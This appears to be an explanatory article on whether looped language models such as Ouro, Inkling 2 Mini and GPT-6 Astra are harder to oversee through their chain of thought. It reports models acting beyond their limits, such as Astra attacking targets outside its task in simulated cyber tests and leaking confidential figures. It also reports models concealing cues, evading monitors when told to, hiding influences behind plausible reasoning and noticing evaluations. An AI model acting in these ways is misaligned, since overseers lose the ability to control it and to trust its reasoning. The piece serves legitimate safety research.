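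Looped models may be easier to inspect for two reasons. First, they have fewer weights to explain. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models with an effective depth of 20 layers, and those with two, four and eight loops have about 61%, 41% and 31% of the weights of an unlooped model. Second, researchers can inspect the model at every loop. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) stresses that they can read such a model at many stages while it computes a single token.

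Both advantages shrink if the same weights do different work on each pass. According to *Inside the Loop* (2026), a looped model might run one algorithm repeatedly, advancing a fixed number of steps per loop, or it might imitate a deeper ordinary network with fewer weights. For *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), researchers trained two looped transformers to follow eight links through a graph. Both repeated a two-layer block, one for eight loops and the other for six. They reached the same target through different intermediate readings, and the six-loop model could not have done it by following one link per loop. The study concludes that "sharing weights does not guarantee the same algorithm". *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, also describes models that add some separate weights for each loop, which gives an inspector more to explain.

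The evidence from language models is more encouraging than that example suggests. Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads, the components that gather information from other tokens, kept recognisable roles across loops in all eight models they checked. An inspector who has identified what a head does therefore need not work it out again for every loop. Wang and Reid found that Huginn's Jacobian lenses were also nearly identical from loop to loop when compared at equal distances from their targets, with a similarity of 0.9991 out of 1, so a lens fitted at one loop should work at the others. In the Continuous Thought Machine, by contrast, a probe for one tick could fail at the next.

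Re-reading the prompt also makes models more stable. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the starting state. Noise four times the size of the state reduced every carry model to broken or unrelated text, while re-read models coped with noise fifty times as large. This difference comes partly from the design, because re-read models start from random numbers anyway and the noise never touches their copy of the prompt. With an intermediate level of noise, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently but refused only 25% of safety-test requests, down from 73%. Most of the changed answers did not comply with the harmful request. An attacker would also need access to the model's internal state, so the result matters more for openly released models than for those behind an interface.

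Steering looped models is harder than reading them. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that using interpretability to intervene while a model runs consistently improved its reasoning accuracy. But Wang and Reid found that an edit to Ouro's hidden state had to be repeated in every remaining loop, because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, edits worked only within about two loops of the point where the researchers measured their effect. An overseer may delete a dangerous concept early in the computation and confirm that it is gone, only for it to return before the model writes the next word.

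## Ouro and Inkling 2 Mini: what extra loops do to written reasoning

Many looped models also produce a chain of thought, so overseers who can't decode a model's hidden states may still be able to rely on what it writes. Extra loops could make that text less useful by letting the model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Matched controls for looped models are hard to find, so the cleanest test is to change only the loop count of one trained model.

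### What the monitorability score measures

Wang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with two versions of Ouro. They added a cue to each question and checked whether the model's chain of thought revealed that it had used the cue. In five of the eight tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was an extra condition the model was supposed to take into account. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, served as the monitor and flagged a run if the text attributed the answer to the cue.

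A model can often pass a question without the cue, so a good monitor need not flag every success. The score allows for this:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

score = min( q / R, 1 )

Here p₁ is the pass rate with the cue, p₀ is the pass rate without it, and q is the share of successful cued runs that the monitor flags. R is the smallest share of those successes that the cue could account for. Suppose a model passes 80% of runs with the cue and 50% without it. R is then (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8 = 0.375. If the monitor flags 30% of the successful cued runs, the score is 0.30/0.375 = 0.8. If it flags 37.5% or more, the score is 1.

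The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score. It is also coarse, because Wang and colleagues computed it separately for each question from four runs. If a model passes all four runs with the cue and three of four without it, R is 0.25, and a single flag is enough for a perfect score. These flaws matter less for comparing the same model at different loop counts with the same monitor, which is how the study mainly used the score. As a check on the monitor, two OpenAI models also judged the Logic task, and all three judges agreed more than 90% of the time.

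### Ouro at four, six and eight loops

Wang and colleagues ran Ouro's reasoning versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, at four loops, as in training, and at six and eight. Each task had between 50 questions (Logic) and 192 (Science), and they compared only those where the cue raised the pass rate at all three loop counts. Besides the plain version of each task, they ran two stress tests that asked the model to keep the cue's influence out of its written reasoning.

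The table gives the scores, in percent, for the stress test that simply told the model not to disclose the cue. The monitor read only the chain of thought.

| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 1.4B, 6 loops | 1.4B, 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 2.6B, 6 loops | 2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
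| Health | 39.4 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| Safety | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Law judgment | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 92.0 |
| Preference | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Average | 63.4 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 59.6 |

In the smaller model, doubling the loop count lowered scores by 36 points on Logic, 17 on Science and 11 on Engineering. The larger model also ended lower on these tasks, but on all three it was more monitorable at six loops than at four. So, at least in that model, reasoning does not become steadily less readable as loops are added. In the other stress test, the larger model's scores stayed about level up to six loops and then fell at eight, for a total drop of about 20 points on both Logic and Science.

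The other five tasks did not show this pattern. On Law judgment, Knowledge and Preference, both models still revealed the cue nearly every time. The cue in these tasks is a condition the model is supposed to use, so answers naturally mention it. On Health, the smaller model became 20 points more monitorable with eight loops, while the larger one lost six points. Safety scores barely changed, but they had little room to fall, because at four loops the monitor already missed most of what it should have flagged. Extra loops thus reduced monitorability mainly on Logic, Science and Engineering, where the cue was the answer to a problem that takes long reasoning. The models wrote about 6,000 to 10,000 tokens per question on these three tasks, compared with 3,000 or fewer on the rest.

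The extra loops had a smaller effect on the plain versions of the tasks, which don't ask the model to hide anything. Going from four loops to eight lowered the average from 71.0% to 68.8% in the smaller model and from 72.2% to 71.9% in the larger one, although science fell by about 16 points in both. The extra loops mattered mostly when the model was told to conceal something. The stress tests therefore measure CoT control as well as monitorability, and the loops may have made Ouro better at following the instruction to conceal.

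In one published Logic example, the model had to match five students to five chapter titles. With four loops, it worked openly towards the user's guess and referred to it 22 times. With six loops, it used the guess to check its own reasoning and referred to it six times. With eight, it gave the same answer and never mentioned the guess.

Reading the final answer along with the chain of thought recovered part of the loss, raising the smaller model's Logic score at eight loops from 41.8% to 59.7%. The final answer alone was a poor substitute for the chain of thought. In the plain version of the Preference task, for example, the smaller model's answers revealed the condition 46% of the time with four loops and under 3% with eight, while its chain of thought scored 100% throughout. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* likewise reports that monitors do far worse when they see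 only a model's actions and outputs. The written reasoning can therefore be the best evidence an overseer has, even in a heavily looped model.

### Length, capability and loops beyond training

Changes in the length of the chain of thought do not explain the results for Ouro, although OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable. The smaller model's Logic score fell furthest, yet its Logic texts grew slightly, from 10,276 tokens to 10,592. Across all the stress tests, changes in length had no significant correlation with changes in monitorability (ρ = 0.25, p = 0.17).

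Capability is a harder confound to remove in most studies. Collecting evidence on recent models, draganover finds that models built on base models that predict text better can consistently do more without written reasoning. The OpenAI team that includes Pachocki reached the same conclusion. If a new looped model writes less informative reasoning, the cause might therefore be its greater capability rather than its loops.

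Doubling the number of loops in Ouro hardly changed its capability. On questions without a cue, the average pass rate rose from 27.0% to 28.1% in the smaller model and from 34.7% to 36.7% in the larger one. Greater capability is therefore an unlikely cause of the falls. But the small change also means that the experiment did not really test the main worry about looped models, that they will use extra loops to solve harder problems silently.

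Another explanation is that six and eight loops are outside the range Ouro was trained for. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a failure called latent overthinking, in which later loops overwrite correct intermediate results and sometimes undo a finished solution. Something similar in Ouro could weaken the connection between its hidden work and its text, even if the model were no better at concealing that work. In the chapter-title example, the eight-loop answer misspelled a title it only had to copy, which may be a small sign of this. The stable pass rates suggest that any damage was limited.

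Wang and colleagues could have avoided the problem by testing at one, two and three loops, but they skipped two loops because Ouro's replies to some hard questions became too repetitive. As a result, they only ever compared the trained setting with an untrained one.

Effective depth alone doesn't explain the results either. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that this depth matters much more than whether layers repeat, and that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 run once. The Ouro models allow a rough check because the smaller one has 24 layers and the larger one 48, so the smaller model at eight loops and the larger at four both run 192 layers per token. When told not to disclose the cue, the smaller model scored 41.8% on Logic at that depth and the larger one 73.6%. The models differ in size, and only the larger was running at its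 trained loop count, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that an overseer can't predict monitorability from depth alone.

### Looped models against ordinary ones

Wang and colleagues also compared six ordinary models with a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. Two of the ordinary models were similar to Nanbeige in number of weights, two in number of stored layers, and two in effective depth.

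Nanbeige was not systematically less monitorable than the six ordinary models. Its average score on the plain tasks was 81.4%, while theirs ranged from 66.1% to 76.9%. When told not to disclose the cue, it scored 78.8%, and only one ordinary model scored higher, at 79.3%. Nanbeige had the highest score on Logic, the task where extra loops had hurt Ouro most, but it was about ten points behind the best ordinary model on Science.

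This is evidence against the idea that any looped model must be hard to monitor, but Nanbeige is a mild case. Its two passes give it an effective depth of 44 layers, which many ordinary models match or exceed. The comparison was also loosely matched, because the ordinary models of similar depth store about ten times as many weights, although they use only about three billion per token, and all of the models were trained differently. Training on more openly worded reasoning could have raised Nanbeige's score regardless of its architecture.

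Other results may differ. Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 post in which Nick Kuhn and others reported that, in one setting, deep recurrent models could be monitored less robustly than ordinary reasoning models.

### Inkling 2 Mini and its variable-loop variant

The American AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model, on 20 November 2026 (*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026). Twelve of its 24 layers run three times for each token and the other 12 run once, so its effective depth is 48 layers. It has 26.4 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them on any one token, and it is small enough to run on a laptop.

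The company also released a research variant whose loop count can vary, and used it for the monitoring experiments. This variant suits the question better than Ouro because extra loops clearly make it more capable.

One measure was the no-CoT time horizon, the time people need for problems that the model solves half the time without chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains one way to estimate it. People solve the problems with a calculator, paper and pencil but no AI, and where no human times exist, a language model estimates them from examples. As a second measure, Redwood uses the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed in any successful attempt out of eight. Horizons depend on the problems chosen, so a change within one model is more informative than a comparison between studies.

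With the same weights, the variable-loop model's horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a separate benchmark of serial reasoning, where each step depends on the one before, the model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. More passes also improved its results on long documents but not on tests of factual knowledge, because looping adds processing but doesn't add to the knowledge stored in the weights.

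These results support the first half of the worry, that loops let a model do more before it writes. But 37 seconds of human effort is still not much, and a plan that would take a person ten minutes to work out should still need a written chain of thought in this model.

The evidence on the text itself is more reassuring, though incomplete. With more loops, the chain of thought became shorter but stayed legible. Coverage, the other component that Emmons and colleagues scored, can still decline when every remaining sentence is clear. If the loops take over two of three written steps, a reader will find the text easy to follow but know less about how the model reached its answer.

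A looped model's output can still be long, even if looping shortens it. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found in an outside test that Inkling 2 Mini produced about 152,000 output tokens per task, 38% more than Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model with the same overall score. Qwen uses about five times as many weights per token, so Inkling may need the extra text to match its score. Inkling also cost about a sixth as much per task, which gives developers a strong reason to build looped models whatever the effect on oversight.

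Thinking Machines also tested for agentic sabotage, in which a model acting as an agent undermines its assigned work. The results did not trend upwards as the company added loops. This is good news about the variant, but a small model may be too weak to sabotage well at any loop count, so the finding may not carry over to a stronger one.

The developer tested its own model and had a commercial interest in showing that looping is compatible with monitoring. But it reported the rise in silent reasoning along with the reassuring results, and anyone can download the variant and repeat the experiments. The most useful next step would be to measure the Ouro study's monitorability score on this model at every loop count from one to ten. That would show whether text from a model that benefits from its loops becomes less informative as well as shorter.

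### The same monitors on written and latent reasoning

Coconut-style models remove the written reasoning that looped models partly keep, so they are a more extreme test of what overseers lose. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared four versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered immediately, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in latent vectors. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI that also trains a decoder to turn each latent vector back into a written step.

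As in the Ouro study, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. A run counted as relying on this hint only if the hint changed the model's answer to match it. The monitor had to judge whether a run relied on the hint without seeing the model's run on the same problem with no hint. The released latent models made little use of hints in mathematics, so Ferreira and colleagues first trained every version to exploit them. They saved copies throughout training to compare the versions at similar levels of reliance.

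They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a random run that relied on the hint than to a random run that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The text monitor in the table was a language model trained to detect this reliance. It read the written reasoning when there was any, the decoded latent vectors for CODI and SIM-CoT, and only the answer for the version without reasoning. The probe used the internal activity at the answer. The values are averages over the saved copies.

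| Version | Text monitor, school maths | Probe, school maths | Probe, commonsense questions | Probe, new set of social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In mathematics, the monitor did almost as well without the written text if it could decode the latent vectors or probe the model. Written reasoning helped there because it often contradicted the model's answer. The answer disagreed with the last written calculation in 79% of runs that relied on the hint, compared with 4% of other runs. Commonsense questions rarely produced such contradictions, since a model can find plausible support for almost any option. When Ferreira and colleagues created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from another question, the text monitor's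 AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

SIM-CoT's special decoder did not help. On commonsense questions, it turned every latent vector into a variation on an uninformative phrase beginning with "People". Training a model to explain its hidden steps therefore did not guarantee useful explanations. The last column also shows that the performance of SIM-CoT's probe fell almost to chance on a new set of questions, so an overseer relying on it there would have had little protection.

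Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written. That holds for their experiment, but the experiment gave written reasoning little chance to help the monitor. In mathematics, the model wrote only bare equations such as 3 × 400 = 1200, so it could not mention the user's guess in words, as Ouro did 22 times in the chapter-title example. The high scores for the version with no reasoning also may not show that the monitor detected reliance on the hint. Because the hint was always correct, a monitor could do well by recognising questions that were too hard for the model to have solved alone.

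The study also doesn't cover looped transformers, and its monitors need access to internal activity. A company that runs its own model has this access, but customers and outside auditors usually see only the text. For them, losing the written reasoning would be much more serious than it appears from the table.

### The loop count as an operator's control

Someone who deploys a variable-loop model can set its loop count without retraining it, which is a simpler control over silent reasoning than most architectural features offer. In the Inkling variant, going from three passes to one cuts the no-CoT horizon from 37 seconds to 16. An operator could run fewer loops during sensitive work to make the model write out more of its reasoning, with some loss of quality, and allow more loops elsewhere.

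Running a model with fewer loops does not always make its written reasoning more revealing. The larger Ouro model scored higher at six loops than at four. Ouro also produced repetitive text at two loops, so an operator can't safely reduce the loops in every model. They would have to measure monitorability at each setting before relying on it.

The loop count can be raised just as easily. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the possibility that a developer trains a model to use many loops, deploys it with few, and increases the number under competitive pressure. Safety tests done at the original setting would then no longer describe the model in use. The loop count used in training is not a firm limit, since the Inkling variant still gained from loops at twice that number. Anyone with some technical skill can make the change to an open-weight model. Evaluations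 should therefore include the highest loop count at which a model still improves, even if its developer plans to deploy it with fewer.

Before they train a model, developers can also decide how much hidden computation to allow. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure based only on the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment settings. Regulators or a company's own safety team could set a limit on it in advance, which is impossible with a monitorability score. Redwood presents the measure as a complement to tests of monitorability and no-CoT capability. Even a very small model can be very deep. The model in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* has only seven million weights, yet it kept improving on very hard sudokus beyond 20,000 effective steps.

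Some models set the number of loops separately for each token, so the operator's setting is only a maximum. Ouro has a gate for this, but the software that Wang and colleagues used did not support it, so every token in their tests went through all the loops. With the gate on, easy tokens would exit early, and most of the extra computation would go to the few tokens that need more reasoning. An overseer might then be able to use a log of loops per token to find where the hidden reasoning took place, much as a recurrent image classifier's running time indicates which images are difficult for it.

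## GPT-6 Astra: the dispute over recurrence in a frontier model

Anyone can change the Inkling variant's loop count and see how its written reasoning changes, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September 2026 as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The public argument over whether recurrence makes Astra harder to oversee has therefore relied on a news report, statements by OpenAI staff, and tests that OpenAI and a few outside groups ran before the release.

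### The report and the replies

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026), OpenAI had limited its use of the method to keep Astra's chain of thought legible, but researchers inside and outside the company worried that rivals would not do the same. In a blog post that day, which Gizmodo quotes, OpenAI promised to deploy the model "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring".

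Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, collected early reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He noted that in July 2026 several OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without any human telling them to, and that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

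Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was more worried about what would follow Astra. He wrote that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". He urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

Pachocki had already replied to the report, writing that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and would share more about Astra's architecture later. He expected monitoring to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". After the release, he put the depth of the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rough estimate appears in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article on Astra with an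 introduction. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Micah Carroll soon made statements similar to Pachocki's. Korbak and Carroll co-wrote OpenAI's November study of monitorability, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

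By then the critics also had OpenAI's test results. Safety researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, said that Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides had signed the same warning a year earlier. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Pachocki all co-wrote that warning, a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) called in *An Alien Mind* for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

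### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI came close to confirming that Astra is looped. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues objected to the report, saying they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. But the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not describe the architecture, and the monitorability section mentions only "any architectural changes". Neither section gives the number of repeated layers or the loop count. In October, Wang and colleagues still described the looped design as speculation.

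Pachocki's factor of two sets a rough limit on Astra's effective depth. Vegesna and Dahal (2026) report in *Computational depth is all you need* that frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years ago. If GPT-4 was typical and Pachocki was counting layers, Astra's effective depth is at most about 200, close to the 192 of the larger Ouro model at its trained setting. That would be deep for a commercial model but far below the thousands of steps that some small looped models can run.

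Vegesna and Dahal stress that many layers in a transformer contribute very little, so two models with the same number of layers can differ in how much reasoning they do without writing it out. Pachocki's figure doesn't rule out training with more loops than OpenAI now uses, and outsiders cannot check the figure.

Some of the early alarm came from a misunderstanding of looping. Kahn wrote that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer, but Ouro and Inkling 2 Mini both write long chains of thought, and so does Astra on many tasks. The dispute is about how much of the reasoning no longer appears in the text.

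### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI tested this by having Astra perform a task and then asking a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a question about what Astra had done. The questions covered whether a hint had influenced the answer, what steps Astra had taken, or a property of the result, such as whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI gave the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

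The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, but it would have received a perfect score in the Ouro study.

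At most lengths, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and a monitor with access to everything also did worse on Astra. The gap in informativeness narrowed as the text got longer. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol, more often wrote almost nothing, and scored lower on nearly every task.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to these shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When the team compared chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed for the longer ones on three tasks but remained on two others. One of these two involved health questions that included a patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. This is a more serious problem than brevity, because an overseer can see that a chain of thought is short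 but may have no reason to doubt a plausible explanation.

Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. Part of the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the patient's opinion or a hint. On a task that involved leaking confidential figures, however, Astra scored better only because it concealed the leak less skilfully. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less inclined to conceal the leak.

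When OpenAI instructed the models to escape detection, Astra succeeded more often than Sol. Monitors generally caught much more when they could also see Astra's actions, and neither model managed to hide long reasoning that a task required.

The press reported that chain-of-thought (CoT) control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. Each test pairs a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Both figures are in the system card, but they apply only to chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The older GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7% in that range. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, and Astra writes shorter ones, so a comparison that ignored length would have overstated the increase.

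UK AISI ran its own tests of CoT control and of no-CoT capability, which it measured as a time horizon on competition mathematics.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CoT control, OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| CoT control, AISI | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon, AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The percentages from the two tests of CoT control differ widely, so neither shows how often Astra could shape its reasoning in ordinary use. The size of the increase is more useful. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then correctly answered the question, which was about a public official's nickname. This shows striking control over the text, but the question needed only recall, so the example doesn't show that Astra can hide a long argument.

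The no-CoT result matters more for the dispute about looping, because extra passes through the layers should directly help with silent reasoning. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its horizon. AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, though it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice and made no overall claim about how easy it is to monitor.

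Outside users of OpenAI's models normally receive summaries of the reasoning, but on long simulated cyber tasks up to 80% of these were missing. An outside overseer could lose more evidence through these gaps, which have nothing to do with architecture, than through any number of loops.

### Better behaviour, according to weaker evidence?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in monitorability alongside improvements in alignment and robustness. The table gives some of the system card's results as percentages. Lower is better in every row.

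| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4 | 0 |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in office tasks, no confirmation policy | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Received a serious misalignment flag in simulated coding work | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Obeyed malicious hidden instructions within 15 attempts | 27.0 | 8.5 |

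OpenAI credits the robustness gains to adversarial training with an automated attacker, and the alignment gains to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. These results provide no evidence that recurrence made Astra more robust.

The coding simulation covered 54,218 tasks and produced 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. This drop is hard to interpret because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour partly by reading the chain of thought, which is less informative in Astra. As a hypothetical example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 37% of Astra's, both models would have had about 91 cases, and the apparent improvement would come entirely from the monitor missing more of Astra's.

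This problem affects the other tests in the table less because they measure what Astra did. An attack on a planted target leaves a trace whether or not Astra wrote about it. Several of the improvements on these tests are also larger, so weaker monitoring is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests. In the coding simulation, its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. With those cases removed, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. These figures depend on the chain of thought, so a model that noticed a test without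 saying so would be counted as unaware.

AISI found more worrying behaviour in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered the limits of its task in its chain of thought and then went beyond them. The written reasoning was useful evidence for investigators here, despite its overall decline.

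OpenAI released Astra because it regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It concedes that if monitorability declines as much again in future models, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.

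### Capability or architecture?

OpenAI's denial in the system card is narrower than the public argument suggests. The company is "quite confident" that the changes in CoT control are not "differentially due to any architectural changes", but it gives no figures for this and does not say the same about no-CoT capability. It did find that CoT control and no-CoT capability rose together. It also found that Astra's CoT control increased especially during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and it was still looking for the cause.

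Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning author, defends the broader claim. In a first note, he argues that reusing layers does not itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds computation before the next token, as any other layers do. If more passes let a model write fewer intermediate steps, making an ordinary model larger would have the same effect. In the longer article that 华尔街见闻 translated, he argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write fewer intermediate steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, used 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, yet nobody called Sol less interpretable for that reason.

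Raschka is right that a short chain of thought is weak evidence of a loop. But his comparison with larger models shows only that looping is not the only thing that can shorten it. OpenAI's earlier evaluation of monitorability found that a smaller model thinking for longer is easier to monitor than a larger one of equal capability. On that evidence, Sol may well be harder to oversee than Luna, even if nobody complained. Raschka's account also doesn't explain the results on the health questions, where the reasoning still revealed less at equal length. Fewer mistakes would make the reasoning shorter but would not make it leave out the patient's influence.

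The most relevant evidence is the November 2026 study by the OpenAI team that includes Pachocki. Its main measure of pretraining is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. If the probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4.

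The study linked lower perplexity to no-CoT capability, which supports the capability explanation. But some architectural changes had the same effect, so Pachocki's statement that monitoring would get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture was incomplete. The study fits the system card's narrower claim because it links CoT control to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. These results suggest that the dispute mixed up two changes in Astra. Architecture may have contributed to its silent reasoning, while its greater control over its CoT probably came mainly from training.

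Capability and architecture are also linked causes, because developers adopt looping to make models more capable for a given amount of compute. Vegesna and Dahal report that greater computational depth made their training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and they project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶, a scale they did not test. If looping lowers perplexity, and lower perplexity lets a model reason silently, then the architecture contributes to silent reasoning even when capability is the direct cause. draganover adds that architectural improvements can raise no-CoT ability more than better text prediction alone would.

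Separating these effects would require comparing Astra with two unlooped versions. A version trained with the same amount of computation would show the loops' total effect, including any effect that comes from changes in capability. A version with the same perplexity would show whether the loops matter beyond capability. Raschka's argument mainly concerns the second comparison, but someone deciding whether to build a looped model also needs the first.

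A very rough calculation suggests that depth explains part of Astra's advantage over Sol in no-CoT horizon, but less than size, data and training together. In the Inkling variant, going from one pass to three doubled the effective depth and multiplied the horizon by about 2.3. AISI's horizon for Astra is 30.9/3.6 ≈ 8.6 times Sol's. If Astra were twice as deep as Sol and gained as much from the extra depth as Inkling did, a factor of 8.6/2.3 ≈ 3.7 would remain for size, data and training. These assumptions are shaky, because Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 and not with Sol, the Inkling and AISI horizons use different problems, and a much larger model may gain more or less from each pass.

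### Precedent and disclosure

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed feared mainly that OpenAI's example would make looping normal, and that competitors would extend it until nobody could follow the reasoning at all. They were less worried about Astra's own reasoning. Their argument can hold even if the loops did little harm in Astra, but it requires that other developers copy the method and use many more loops, and that the extra loops make models harder to monitor.

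Commercial incentives make the first two steps plausible. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to copy a model by training a smaller one on its written reasoning, which American companies have accused Chinese companies of doing. Vegesna and Dahal already propose networks ten million layers deep and regard writing out intermediate reasoning as an inefficient substitute for depth. The evidence for the third step is weaker, because extra loops made Ouro harder to monitor on only some tasks.

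Looping was already available before Astra, since researchers had published Huginn and other looped models. OpenAI's use of it in Astra suggests that the method works in a leading product. OpenAI's stated restraint could also set a precedent, but only if competitors know what the limit is. "Within a factor of two of GPT-4" is a poor standard because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it measured either model.

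Pachocki and his critics both fear a race, but they disagree about what would start it. Kokotajlo thinks competitors will follow OpenAI's architecture, while Pachocki thinks exaggerated reports could persuade them that OpenAI has already given up on readable reasoning. A published, checkable limit on depth would address both concerns and would be the kind of technical specification Kokotajlo asked for.

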